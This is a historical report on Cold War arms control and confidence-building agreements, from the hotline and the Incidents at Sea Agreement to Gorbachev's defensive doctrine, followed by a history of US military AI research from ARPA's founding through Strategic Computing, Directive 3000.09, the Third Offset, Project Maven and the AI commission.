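During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, one of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in full. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, soon known as the hotline. It did not restrict either side's forces. Its first serious use came in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, the United States launched aircraft from its carriers in the Mediterranean. President Johnson used the link to tell Soviet leaders that the planes were only going to help the ship. He may have prevented a dangerous misunderstanding, though nobody knows what Soviet commanders would have done without the message.

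For years, American and Soviet crews harassed each other at sea. Ships cut across one another's paths and sometimes collided, and aircraft flew low over the other side's ships. The United States proposed talks in April 1968. On 25 May, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several close passes of the carrier USS *Essex*, killing everyone on board. The Soviet government agreed to talks in late 1970, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972.

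Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, sets out the rules. Ships had to stay well clear of each other, and a ship shadowing another had to keep far enough away to avoid any risk of collision. Crews could no longer simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots could not perform aerobatics over ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side also had to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints went through the naval attachés in the two capitals.

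Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans preferred general rules of conduct, partly because they wanted to keep watching Soviet ships from close range. The agreement also left out submerged submarines, at American insistence. Naval staffs settled the rest in only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to their practical approach and the lack of political attention.

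The agreement also required the navies to meet every year. Before the first review, in Washington in May 1973, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told the American delegates to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets" and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) also reports that Weinel won over his Soviet counterpart, whose luggage had gone missing, by joking that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. The meeting led to a protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to merchant ships.

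Incidents then became much less frequent. Pedrozo, citing an article by a retired American admiral, reports a fall from 100 a year to 40 within two years. It is hard to know how reliable these figures are, because they depend on what each navy chose to count and report. But Winkler also finds a substantial drop over the first decade, so it seems clear that incidents declined.

The cause is less clear. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, found that incidents had already fallen sharply in late 1968 and 1969, after American complaints but before any agreement. They rose again in 1970, when the Soviet navy held an exercise with more than 200 vessels. Redden and Saunders write that both sides then wanted rules because they feared a collision could start a larger war, each was now spying on the other in similar ways, and relations were improving. A Soviet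 interpreter also told the Americans privately that naval leaders doubted whether some of their young captains could handle their ships safely. These concerns and the improving relations could have reduced incidents without a signed agreement.

But these explanations fit the 1980s less well. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended the improvement in relations, and in April 1980 the Americans counted eight violations against the USS *Harlan County*, a ship watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review of the agreement. A Pentagon lawyer objected that postponing it might let the Soviets treat the agreement as broken, and that the review was the proper place to complain. American officers went to Moscow in May as planned, where their hosts repeatedly reminded them that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.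 The Americans declined the usual excursions.

The reviews also changed particular practices. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that the Americans would raise a pattern of Soviet harassment at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets complained about how American fighters approached their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, quotes both remarks. Later in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels looking for the wreckage. The harassment stopped after the United States protested under the agreement. Most of this testimony comes from American officers, and Soviet orders from the time would be better evidence. Still, a change in a practice after a complaint about it is far more informative than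 a fall in the total number of incidents.

The Soviet navy had its own reasons for complying with the agreement. No other Soviet service dealt directly with an American counterpart, and Captain Edward Melanson, an American delegate, thought the Soviet admirals valued the agreement because it set them apart from the other services. The agreement lasted partly because it gave the navy something it wanted, which fits Allison's theory of competing organisations within a state.

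Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, is more sceptical. In the abstract for a Wilson Center talk, *Beyond Competition?*, Zhang argues that both governments cared most about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other aims, and that they merely changed the form of their confrontation. Even the agreement's best-known success offers some support for this. Pedrozo notes that almost 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 without a serious incident. But *A Tale of Two Fleets* (2004), by Lyle Goldstein and Yuri Zhukov, describes Soviet ships practising attacks on the American carriers as the crisis wound down.

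The agreement also could not settle disputes about where ships were allowed to go. In February 1988, two Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union. The crews knew the rules for avoiding a collision, but their governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

On the four-level scale, the agreement changed communication and operating conduct. The communication lasted, and the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) reports a meeting nearly half a century after the signing. Neither side built fewer ships because of the agreement, and Lehman praised it while trying to expand the American fleet to 600 ships. Its record is still the reason several authors have since proposed a version for military AI.

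### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The day after the navies signed their agreement, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which, unlike that agreement, limited weapons. It allowed each country only two sites for shooting down long-range missiles, one near its capital and one at a missile field, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The treaty also banned the development, testing and deployment of missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each side checked compliance mainly with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's.

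American supporters of giving up missile defences argued that two countries would both be safer if they left themselves open to retaliation. A country that could shoot down a few dozen missiles could not stop a full attack, but it might hope to strike first, destroy most of its enemy's missiles on the ground and intercept the rest. Its enemy would then have to build more missiles, and in a crisis might feel pressure to fire them before losing them.

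Soviet leaders did not accept this argument at first. When Defense Secretary McNamara explained it to Premier Alexei Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin was indignant because he believed that defence was moral and offence was not. Five years later, his government signed a treaty based on the American argument.

Emanuel Adler argued in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) that a small group of American scientists and strategists developed the theory of arms control in the late 1950s, persuaded American officials to adopt it, and taught it to Soviet scientists. Much of the contact took place at Pugwash, a series of unofficial conferences on nuclear weapons that began in 1957. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) added more about the Soviet side. American physicists presented the case against missile defence at a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, and Soviet participants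 objected. Over the next few years, Evangelista argues, Soviet physicists such as Mikhail Millionshchikov came to accept the case and presented it to officials in Moscow.

Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. The missile defence they were building around Moscow could not cope with missiles that carried several warheads or released decoys. They stopped work on part of it in about 1968, before formal talks on strategic weapons began in November 1969. The United States was planning a more advanced system, Safeguard. A government with a poor defence and a rival about to build a better one would want a limit on both, whatever it thought about the theory. The decision to stop work in Moscow came after both the scientists' early meetings and the technical problems, so its date doesn't show which of them led to it.

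Soviet military writing provides evidence for both views. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American negotiating team, later found late-1960s articles in *Military Thought*, the Soviet General Staff's restricted journal, acknowledging that neither side could escape retaliation. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, argued in 1977 that Soviet officers still planned to fight and win a nuclear war, and pointed to their investment in civil defence and large missiles.

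The Soviet Union's later actions suggest that it accepted the bargain more than the theory. It never built a nationwide missile defence, but it kept and modernised the one around Moscow and went on spending heavily on shelters and air defence. It also built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the borders, where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites found the radar in 1983, and the Soviet foreign minister admitted in 1989 that it was a violation.

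The effect of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on weapons programmes is easier to see in the United States. In 1969 Nixon planned up to twelve Safeguard sites, but the army finished only one, in North Dakota. The treaty required most of this reduction, though Congress might well have forced part of it anyway. The Senate approved the first sites in August 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie, and in 1975 Congress decided to close the North Dakota site just as it became fully operational. American supporters of the treaty had hoped it would reduce the need for more offensive warheads, but both the United States and the Soviet Union kept adding them to their missiles.

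### The Biological Weapons Convention

Compliance with the ABM Treaty could be verified because radars and launch sites are large and fixed. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, covered weapons that are much easier to hide. Members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that had no peaceful justification, and to destroy any weapons they had within nine months of entry into force. They could still grow dangerous bacteria to make vaccines, which required much the same equipment as making weapons.

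The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could consult the accused or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation. American officials knew they could not verify compliance but thought they were giving up little. Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the convention, because American advisers doubted their military value and feared that poorer countries would copy them. The treaty did not cause the destruction of the American stockpile, which was a major change in a weapons programme.

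The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and developed plague, anthrax and smallpox weapons. At its height in the 1980s the whole Soviet effort employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists believed them. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

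In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas trace the program's expansion partly to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist who persuaded political leaders that genetic engineering would make new kinds of weapons possible. Scientists could get money for modern biology more easily by offering their work to the military. In this case, domestic experts pushed doctrine toward more weapons rather than toward the restraint that scholars sometimes credit to experts.

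Suspicion may also have contributed, since many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In the 1960s and early 1970s the FBI used double agents to feed Moscow false reports about American chemical and perhaps biological weapons, and Garthoff later suggested that this had encouraged the Soviet belief. If so, the FBI may have made the security dilemma worse while other American officials were negotiating to ease it. However, the evidence for this is thin, and the Soviets probably had stronger motives for a programme of that size.

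In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange yearly information about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union omitted its weapons work from its declarations. The exchange could reassure other members only if the declarations were honest, and a state hiding a forbidden programme could easily submit a false one. The convention did not restrain Soviet doctrine or programmes, although it would have given a state without such weapons a legal reason not to start developing them. A promise not to develop certain kinds of software would be just as hard to check.

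### From Helsinki to Stockholm

In Europe, diplomats tried to make surprise attack harder without reducing any country's army. In the Helsinki Final Act of August 1975, thirty-five states agreed to announce large military exercises in advance. They included the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and every European country except Albania. In September 1986 the same states agreed on much stricter measures in Stockholm. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* gives the terms of both agreements.

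| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises to announce | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; 3,000 troops for amphibious landings or parachute drops |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Forecasts | None | Yearly calendar; no exercise above 40,000 troops unless listed in it, and none above 75,000 unless forecast two years ahead |
| Foreign observers | At the host's choice | Required from 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for landings and drops |
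| Soviet territory covered | 250 kilometres from its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Inspection | None | On request, without a right of refusal |

The Helsinki measures were easy to evade. In September 1981, while Poland's government was trying to contain the Solidarity trade union, the Soviet Union held an exercise of about 100,000 troops near the Polish border. It announced the exercise but left out the number of soldiers. Other governments could protest but had no right to inspect the exercise.

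Under the Stockholm rules, a state that doubted another's compliance could demand to inspect a specific area. The host had to answer within 24 hours and let the inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request. Up to four inspectors could then spend 48 hours examining the area from the ground, the air or both. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. Hosts could also close off sensitive sites, and they did not have to give advance notice of exercises called without warning to the troops involved. Even so, the rules made it hard to gather an invasion force near a border for several weeks and pass it off as routine training.

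Under this report's definitions, the limits at 40,000 and 75,000 troops are arms control because they forbid unannounced exercises above those sizes. The other provisions are confidence-building measures. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, calls the accord the first arms control agreement since the SALT II treaty of 1979.

States used their new rights at once. In April 1988 a British defence minister told parliament that foreign observers had been entitled to attend eight Warsaw Pact exercises and nine NATO ones in the previous year. Soviet and East German inspectors had examined four NATO exercises, and American and British inspectors had examined five Warsaw Pact ones (Hansard 1988). They found no violations. Joseph Schärli, who helped negotiate the document, concluded from the reports of 18 inspections that states generally wanted to follow the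 rules, though he had heard rumours that some had not followed them in spirit. In December 1990 another British minister described inspections on demand as "routine" (Hansard 1990).

The Stockholm measures affected communication and how forces operated. They may also have made it easier for the Soviet Union to accept inspectors at its missile bases under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty a year later. But Soviet diplomats in Stockholm spent eighteen months proposing general declarations, and their government accepted inspections only in the late summer of 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in March 1985. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, went to Stockholm to announce the concession, which many of his own officers disliked. So the agreement depended on a change in Moscow that had already begun.

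### Gorbachev's defensive doctrine

For decades the Soviet army had planned to answer any war in Europe with a rapid tank offensive through West Germany. Soviet officials called this doctrine defensive because it assumed that NATO would start the war, but that gave West Germans little reason to feel reassured. In 1986 Gorbachev began to speak of "reasonable sufficiency", meaning forces large enough to defend the country and no larger. The Warsaw Pact adopted an explicitly defensive doctrine in May 1987, but Western officials were doubtful because the Soviet tanks were still in place.

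On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev announced unilateral military cuts at the UN General Assembly. The Soviet Union would reduce its armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth of the total, within two years. It would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. Together with other cuts in Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union, this would remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft.

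The type of forces withdrawn mattered as much as the number. Gorbachev also promised to withdraw assault troops and river-crossing equipment, which an army needs to advance across Germany but can largely do without in defence. In Jervis's terms, the Soviet Union was making its forces easier to recognise as defensive. This is the only one of the six cases with a clear effect at all four levels, including a rewritten doctrine and large cuts to existing forces.

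Evangelista credits contacts between Soviet and Western experts with much of this. Since the early 1980s, West European researchers such as Anders Boserup in Denmark and Albrecht von Müller in West Germany had been designing armies that could defend territory but not seize it. They discussed these designs with Soviet scholars, notably in a Pugwash group on conventional forces. One participant, Andrei Kokoshin of the Institute for the Study of the USA and Canada in Moscow, worked with a retired general, Valentin Larionov, on a study of the Battle of Kursk in 1943, where the Soviet army had chosen to defend first. Their study gave the foreign idea a respectable Soviet precedent. In late 1987 Boserup, von Müller and two colleagues wrote to Gorbachev about their proposals and received a favourable reply. The cuts announced a year later resembled what they had recommended.

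Historians can similarly trace an idea about verification from a conference to an adviser and then to a decision. In the summer of 1986, while Soviet diplomats in Stockholm were still resisting inspection, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov arranged for American scientists from a private environmental group to install seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Velikhov advised Gorbachev and knew these scientists from earlier meetings.

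Evangelista also explains why the contacts had so little effect before 1985. In a highly centralised state, experts with new ideas struggled to reach the leader, but a leader who accepted their ideas could impose them on everyone else. Adler's account of the ABM Treaty fits this, since the Soviet institutes that had learned arms control from Americans in the 1960s still existed when Gorbachev sought advice.

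Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that the Soviet Union retreated mainly because it could no longer afford to compete. Its economic growth had been slowing since the 1960s. The CIA estimated that the military took around 15 percent or more of Soviet output in the 1980s, compared with about 6 percent of the much larger US economy. Western companies were also spreading research and production across many countries, and the Soviet Union, shut out of these networks, was falling further behind in electronics and computing.

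Brooks and Wohlforth's best evidence is that many conservatives said they accepted that the country had to cut back. If new ideas from abroad had caused the change, officials who rejected those ideas should have opposed it. Akhromeyev, who did not admire Western peace researchers, wrote in his memoirs that by 1985 the economy could not sustain the confrontation with the United States and NATO. Gorbachev also told the Politburo in November 1988 that his domestic reforms would fail if the army stayed as it was, according to notes taken by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev.

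Robert English, whose *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000) traces Soviet reformers back to the 1950s, answered that economic decline left leaders with several options. They could have cut spending quietly, demanded Western concessions for every tank they gave up, or struggled on for another decade. North Korea has carried a far heavier military burden for much longer. English also distrusted memoirs in which conservatives claim to have seen the need for cuts all along. Akhromeyev did accept reductions, but he opposed making them unless the West took a matching step, and his departure as chief of the General Staff became public on the day of Gorbachev's speech.

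The timing of the cuts is also a problem for the economic explanation. The Soviet economy was already in trouble when Gorbachev took office, yet by most Western estimates military spending kept rising until 1988. Brooks and Wohlforth can reply that five-year plans are slow to change and that Gorbachev first hoped to revive growth by other means. That reply is fair, but it makes their theory hard to test, because almost any date for the cuts between 1985 and 1991 would fit it.

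The two sides are partly explaining different things. Economic decline better explains why the Soviet Union cut its forces at all, because a thriving economy would have given Gorbachev much less reason to listen to critics of the army. It does not explain why he gave up bridging equipment and tank divisions in Germany, when disbanding poorly equipped units at home would have been easier and might have saved as much. The experts' influence explains that choice more convincingly, though some of the ideas may have come from the Soviet military. Soviet officers had already been debating defensive operations, and a staff officer told to reassure NATO could have worked out that it feared bridging equipment and tanks.

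Western governments also contributed, sometimes by expressing doubt. When US Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci met Soviet Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov in Bern in March 1988, he said that he could not yet see the new doctrine in Soviet forces. Gorbachev may have chosen such visible cuts partly to answer that complaint. Nobody has shown how much it influenced him compared with the budget or the advice of Kokoshin and Velikhov. The General Staff's planning papers for 1986 to 1988, which might show whose proposals its officers were working from, remain largely closed.

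## American AI research under defence doctrine, 1958 to 2022

By 1983 the Pentagon had paid for much of American AI research for two decades. At first it gave the researchers almost no military instructions, but that year its research agency proposed spending about $600 million on intelligent machines, partly to help American forces hold off the larger Soviet army, which had tank divisions in Eastern Europe.

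### From open funding to military relevance

President Eisenhower created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) notes that such crises still shape the agencies that fund American computing. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) describes ARPA's first job as restraining the armed services, one of which wanted a base on the moon. The agency, by then renamed DARPA, commissioned their history but stopped paying for it before they finished.

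ARPA opened a computing office in 1962 under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. He had worked on an air-defence study that led to SAGE, a network of radars and computers for tracking Soviet bombers. Licklider wanted people and computers to solve problems together, and assumed that military uses would follow. Most of the office's money went to a few universities, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon, recalled that his group described its plans only in general terms and, once it had the money, "we did what we thought was right with it".

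The Soviet threat explains why ARPA had money to give, but explains much less about what researchers did with it. ARPA's managers built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, so that researchers could share expensive computers, and the armed services took an interest only after the network worked.

This freedom ended because of the Vietnam War. In 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield, who thought the Pentagon was out of control, added section 203 to the defence authorisation for fiscal year 1970. It required research projects to have a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function", according to GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a report by Congress's auditors. This was narrower than the ban on basic research that histories often describe. The Pentagon went further than the law required. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203*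 reported in 1970 that officials were also stopping projects paid for with money left over from earlier years.

Congress relaxed the test the following year, but officials kept many of the new habits. In 1972 ARPA added "Defense" to its name as a reminder of its purpose, becoming DARPA. George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, demanded milestones and practical results from AI researchers. He cut funding for speech recognition research when it missed its targets, and supported a simulated Navy command centre. Basic research fell from about 60 percent of the computing office's budget in the early 1970s to 42 percent in fiscal year 1980.

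Some of this change may have been relabelling. Larry Roberts, who ran the office during the Mansfield episode, said that ARPA wrote its AI submissions to Congress to emphasise possible impact over theory. But the speech researchers did lose their funding. According to a history by the Good Science Project, which studies how governments fund science, the growth of bureaucracy and procurement rules after Vietnam and Watergate was perhaps the largest change DARPA has ever gone through. The pressure for this change came from American politics, not from a new Pentagon view of the Soviet threat that required AI to become more practical.

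### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Robert Kahn, who took over the computing office in 1979, wanted to restore its research budget. He thought that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for large advances, and that advances in each would help the others. In October 1981 the Japanese government announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers with human-like intelligence. Robert Cooper, who had become DARPA's director that summer, liked Kahn's idea but doubted that Congress would pay for it without clear military uses.

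Successive drafts of the proposal survive, so it is possible to see what changed as Cooper prepared to sell it.

| Draft | Main justification | Military applications | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1982 | Competition with Japan | Mostly left for later | $648 million to $730 million over six years |
| May 1983 | The Soviet Union | Pilot's assistant, battle management, underwater vehicle | $689 million for a first phase |
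| October 1983 | Defence against "massed forces" | Pilot's associate, naval battle management, land vehicle | About $600 million over five years |

The rival and the weapons changed between drafts, but the proposed research hardly did. All three drafts called for faster chips, new kinds of computer and better AI. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* says that Kahn's original programme was not considered sellable in Washington, so Cooper built the pitch around three military systems. War on the Rocks gives a more conventional account, in which DARPA saw that the armed forces would urgently need faster computing and started the programme to provide it. The drafts fit the Good Science Project's account better.

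The final version, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), argued that the armed forces depended on smarter weapons to "hold the field against superior numbers". The chapter on the military problem doesn't name the Soviet Union, but nearly all readers in 1983 would have thought of its army. Since the late 1970s, Pentagon leaders had planned to offset the Warsaw Pact's larger forces in Europe with better sensors and more accurate weapons.

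DARPA also argued that existing computers were too rigid for war, citing a radar used in a recent conflict. Enemy pilots, whose own side had the same radar, came over the horizon in groups of four and then split up in four directions. The computer aimed at the middle of the group and lost track of all four. Even in an emergency, engineers needed several days to correct the software.

DARPA used this argument to set requirements for each level of the research. An outnumbered army could use unmanned vehicles to scout behind enemy lines, so DARPA proposed one that could drive 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The vehicle would need an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist by applying a large number of if-then rules, to plan its route. DARPA estimated that this system would need 6,500 rules and would have to apply 7,000 a second, while existing systems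 applied 50 to 100. The vehicle's computer would also need to carry out between 10 billion and 100 billion instructions a second to detect obstacles in time. The most powerful conventional computers of the day carried out 30 to 40 million, and the vehicle's computer had to fit on board and use less than a kilowatt of power. Only new chips and computers with many processors working at once could come close to meeting these requirements.

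The other two applications also required particular AI technologies. The pilot's associate would monitor the aircraft and advise the pilot, and it needed speech recognition that could understand the pilot over cockpit noise. The battle management system would help the commander of an aircraft carrier group guess the enemy's intentions and compare possible responses. It needed an expert system of about 20,000 rules and software that could understand ordinary English.

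These requirements narrowed the research from the sixteen areas of AI in Kahn's first draft to a final plan that concentrated on vision, speech, natural language and expert systems. But the choice of weapons was partly arbitrary. Roland and Shiman note that the three finally chosen gave each armed service something of its own. DARPA wrote that an underwater vehicle might be better than the land vehicle, and a system for land battles better than the naval one. If the size of Soviet forces in Europe had determined the research, a system for managing land battles would have been the obvious first choice.

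DARPA planned to spend $295 million in the first three fiscal years, starting with $50 million in 1984. Only $48 million, about 16 percent, was for the three military applications, although their share was to grow later. Most of the rest was for the underlying technology and shared research tools, as Kahn had wanted from the start.

Competition with Japan mattered most in Congress. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford, had visited Japan and warned legislators that it might take the lead in AI as it had in cars and consumer electronics. A senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee told Cooper that $50 million was too little for the first year. Cooper and Kahn privately thought that Japan was far behind and on the wrong technical path. Cooper later admitted that "we trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies" and said he had gone to Japan to gather material for the argument.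 Cooper presented a commercial rival's civilian project as a danger to the nation, and Congress approved the programme in December 1983, which comes close to what Buzan and Wæver call securitisation.

Some computer scientists objected. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which grew out of an electronic discussion group at a Xerox laboratory in California, warned that the programme would lead to "killer robots" and to machines that made decisions about nuclear war. Most researchers still accepted the funding. According to Roland and Shiman, the protest improved the programme's reputation inside the Pentagon.

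Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, made a more practical objection in an appendix to a Pentagon advisory report. He wrote that the military would do better to encourage small, powerful computers, which commercial competition was already improving. He was largely right. Kahn had not foreseen how important personal computers would become, and companies competing to sell them eventually spent far more on research than the government spent on all of Strategic Computing.

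DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993. The land vehicle reached about 20 kilometres an hour on test roads in Colorado, but its software could not reliably interpret its camera images, and DARPA cancelled it. Carnegie Mellon continued the work with a series of self-driving vans. DARPA also cancelled the pilot's associate after it had produced some useful parts. The battle management project was more successful and produced two working planning systems for the Navy. DART, software added later to plan the movement of troops and supplies, was so useful in the 1991 Gulf War that some people credited it with repaying everything DARPA had spent on AI under the programme.

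Progress in the underlying research was just as uneven. Speech recognition and natural language met or exceeded their goals, while vision and expert systems fell short. Computers with thousands of processors became practical for some scientific problems, and by the end of the 1980s DARPA had quietly replaced the goal of machine intelligence with that of faster computing. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that it would be misleading to call the programme a failure, because its goals were so varied and changed as researchers learned more. That is a fair judgement of the research, but the programme served the doctrine less well, since the systems that survived were the ones the technology could support, not necessarily the ones the military had most wanted. The collapse of the Soviet Union also removed the army's need for robots to resist Soviet tanks.

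Interest in the robot scout continued after its original purpose had gone. In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. DARPA held a desert race for driverless cars in 2004, which no car finished, and another in 2005, which a Stanford team won. The team's leader, Sebastian Thrun, then started Google's self-driving car project. The Army fell far short of the goal, but commercial driverless taxis eventually began carrying passengers in American cities.

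### Directive 3000.09

By 2012 the armed forces had thousands of drones, and engineers could see how to let them choose their own targets. On 21 November that year, Ashton Carter, the deputy defense secretary, signed Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's first general policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive named no foreign rival, and its stated purpose was to reduce the chance that a malfunction, an enemy hacker or a confused operator would cause a weapon to attack something its commander had not intended.

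The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not say what level is appropriate, so a commander's decision to launch a weapon into a particular area might be enough. It also requires realistic testing, training, and controls that operators can understand. Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces may use them.

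The 2012 version exempted several types of weapon from this senior review. These included supervised defensive systems, such as a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it, and weapons that use non-lethal force against equipment, such as radar jammers. A drone that hunted for enemy tanks on its own would have needed the review, though the deputy secretary could waive it in cases of urgent military need. The directive therefore never banned autonomous weapons or required a person to approve every attack, although many people, including some inside the Pentagon, thought it did both.

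The directive worked through procurement. A programme manager who wanted to build an unsupervised lethal weapon needed extra approval, and might have chosen a supervised design to avoid it. How often this happened is unknown. The Pentagon announced no approvals under the review in the directive's first decade, which could mean that the rule discouraged such weapons or that nobody had a design ready.

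Pentagon staff had been working on the policy for well over a year when Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, two days before Carter signed the directive. Here too, the timing is weak evidence of cause. Governments began discussing such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons only in 2014, at first in informal meetings of experts, so those talks cannot explain the original directive.

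Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a revised version in January 2023. It kept the standard of human judgment, added the AI ethical principles the Pentagon had adopted in 2020, and created a working group to guide programmes through the review. It also widened the exemptions to cover supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles against attacking equipment. A 2026 order requires another update, and Tan argues that the definitions need updating rather than replacing.

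### The Third Offset and Project Maven

China and Russia returned to the centre of American planning in 2014. That November, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced what became known as the Third Offset Strategy. American planners counted two earlier offsets, nuclear weapons in the 1950s and stealth aircraft and precision weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, both meant to compensate for the Soviet Union's larger forces. By 2014, China and Russia had their own accurate missiles, which could threaten the bases and aircraft carriers that American forces depended on. Robert Work, the deputy secretary who led the effort, concluded that AI and autonomy offered the best chance of regaining an advantage, especially by helping people make decisions faster.

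The Pentagon supported the strategy mainly through its research budget, with about $18 billion planned over five years. Officials had recognised that the Pentagon no longer led the field, so in 2015 it also opened an office in Silicon Valley to buy technology from companies that did not normally work for the military.

The breakthrough that interested Work and his colleagues came from the University of Toronto. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a large margin with a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following written rules. They trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Hinton had moved to Canada from Carnegie Mellon in 1987, partly because he did not want to take Pentagon money. Strategic Computing had concentrated on expert systems, not the neural networks that later transformed military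 AI. Work and his colleagues started with a military problem, but in this case doctrine followed technology, because their answer changed when they saw what companies and universities could do.

Project Maven was the first large test of that answer. Work set it up in April 2017 to apply commercial image recognition to drone video. Analysts spent hours searching the video for people and vehicles, and had far more of it than they could examine. Although Work worried mainly about China and Russia, he gave Maven the immediate task of supporting the campaign against Islamic State. A small team hired companies to train the software, and military analysts were using it by the end of the year. Drones had been collecting the video under existing counterterrorism plans, so the military first used the new technology to speed up an old routine, much as Allison would have expected.

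Google worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. After Google's involvement became public in March 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw and promise never to build technology for war, and some resigned. Google said its work was for non-offensive purposes, but in June it told staff that it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, a restriction it dropped in 2025.

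The protest changed Google's policy and made Pentagon officials worry about their access to the best engineers, but other companies took over the work on Maven and the Pentagon expanded it. In 2019 Microsoft employees objected to a contract worth up to $479 million to supply the Army with augmented-reality headsets, but the company kept it. Employees have the most influence when their skills are scarce and the contract is a small part of the company's business. Both were true at Google in 2018. A company whose main customer is the Pentagon would have had much less reason to give way.

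### The Commission and the chip controls

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Work was vice chair. The other members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In their final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was not ready to compete in AI and that China had the resources to overtake it. The Chinese government had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in the field by 2030.

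The commissioners recommended doubling government spending on non-military AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and making the armed forces "AI-ready" by 2025. They opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons because they did not expect Russia or China to keep to one. But they recommended that the United States affirm that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and ask Russia and China to do the same.

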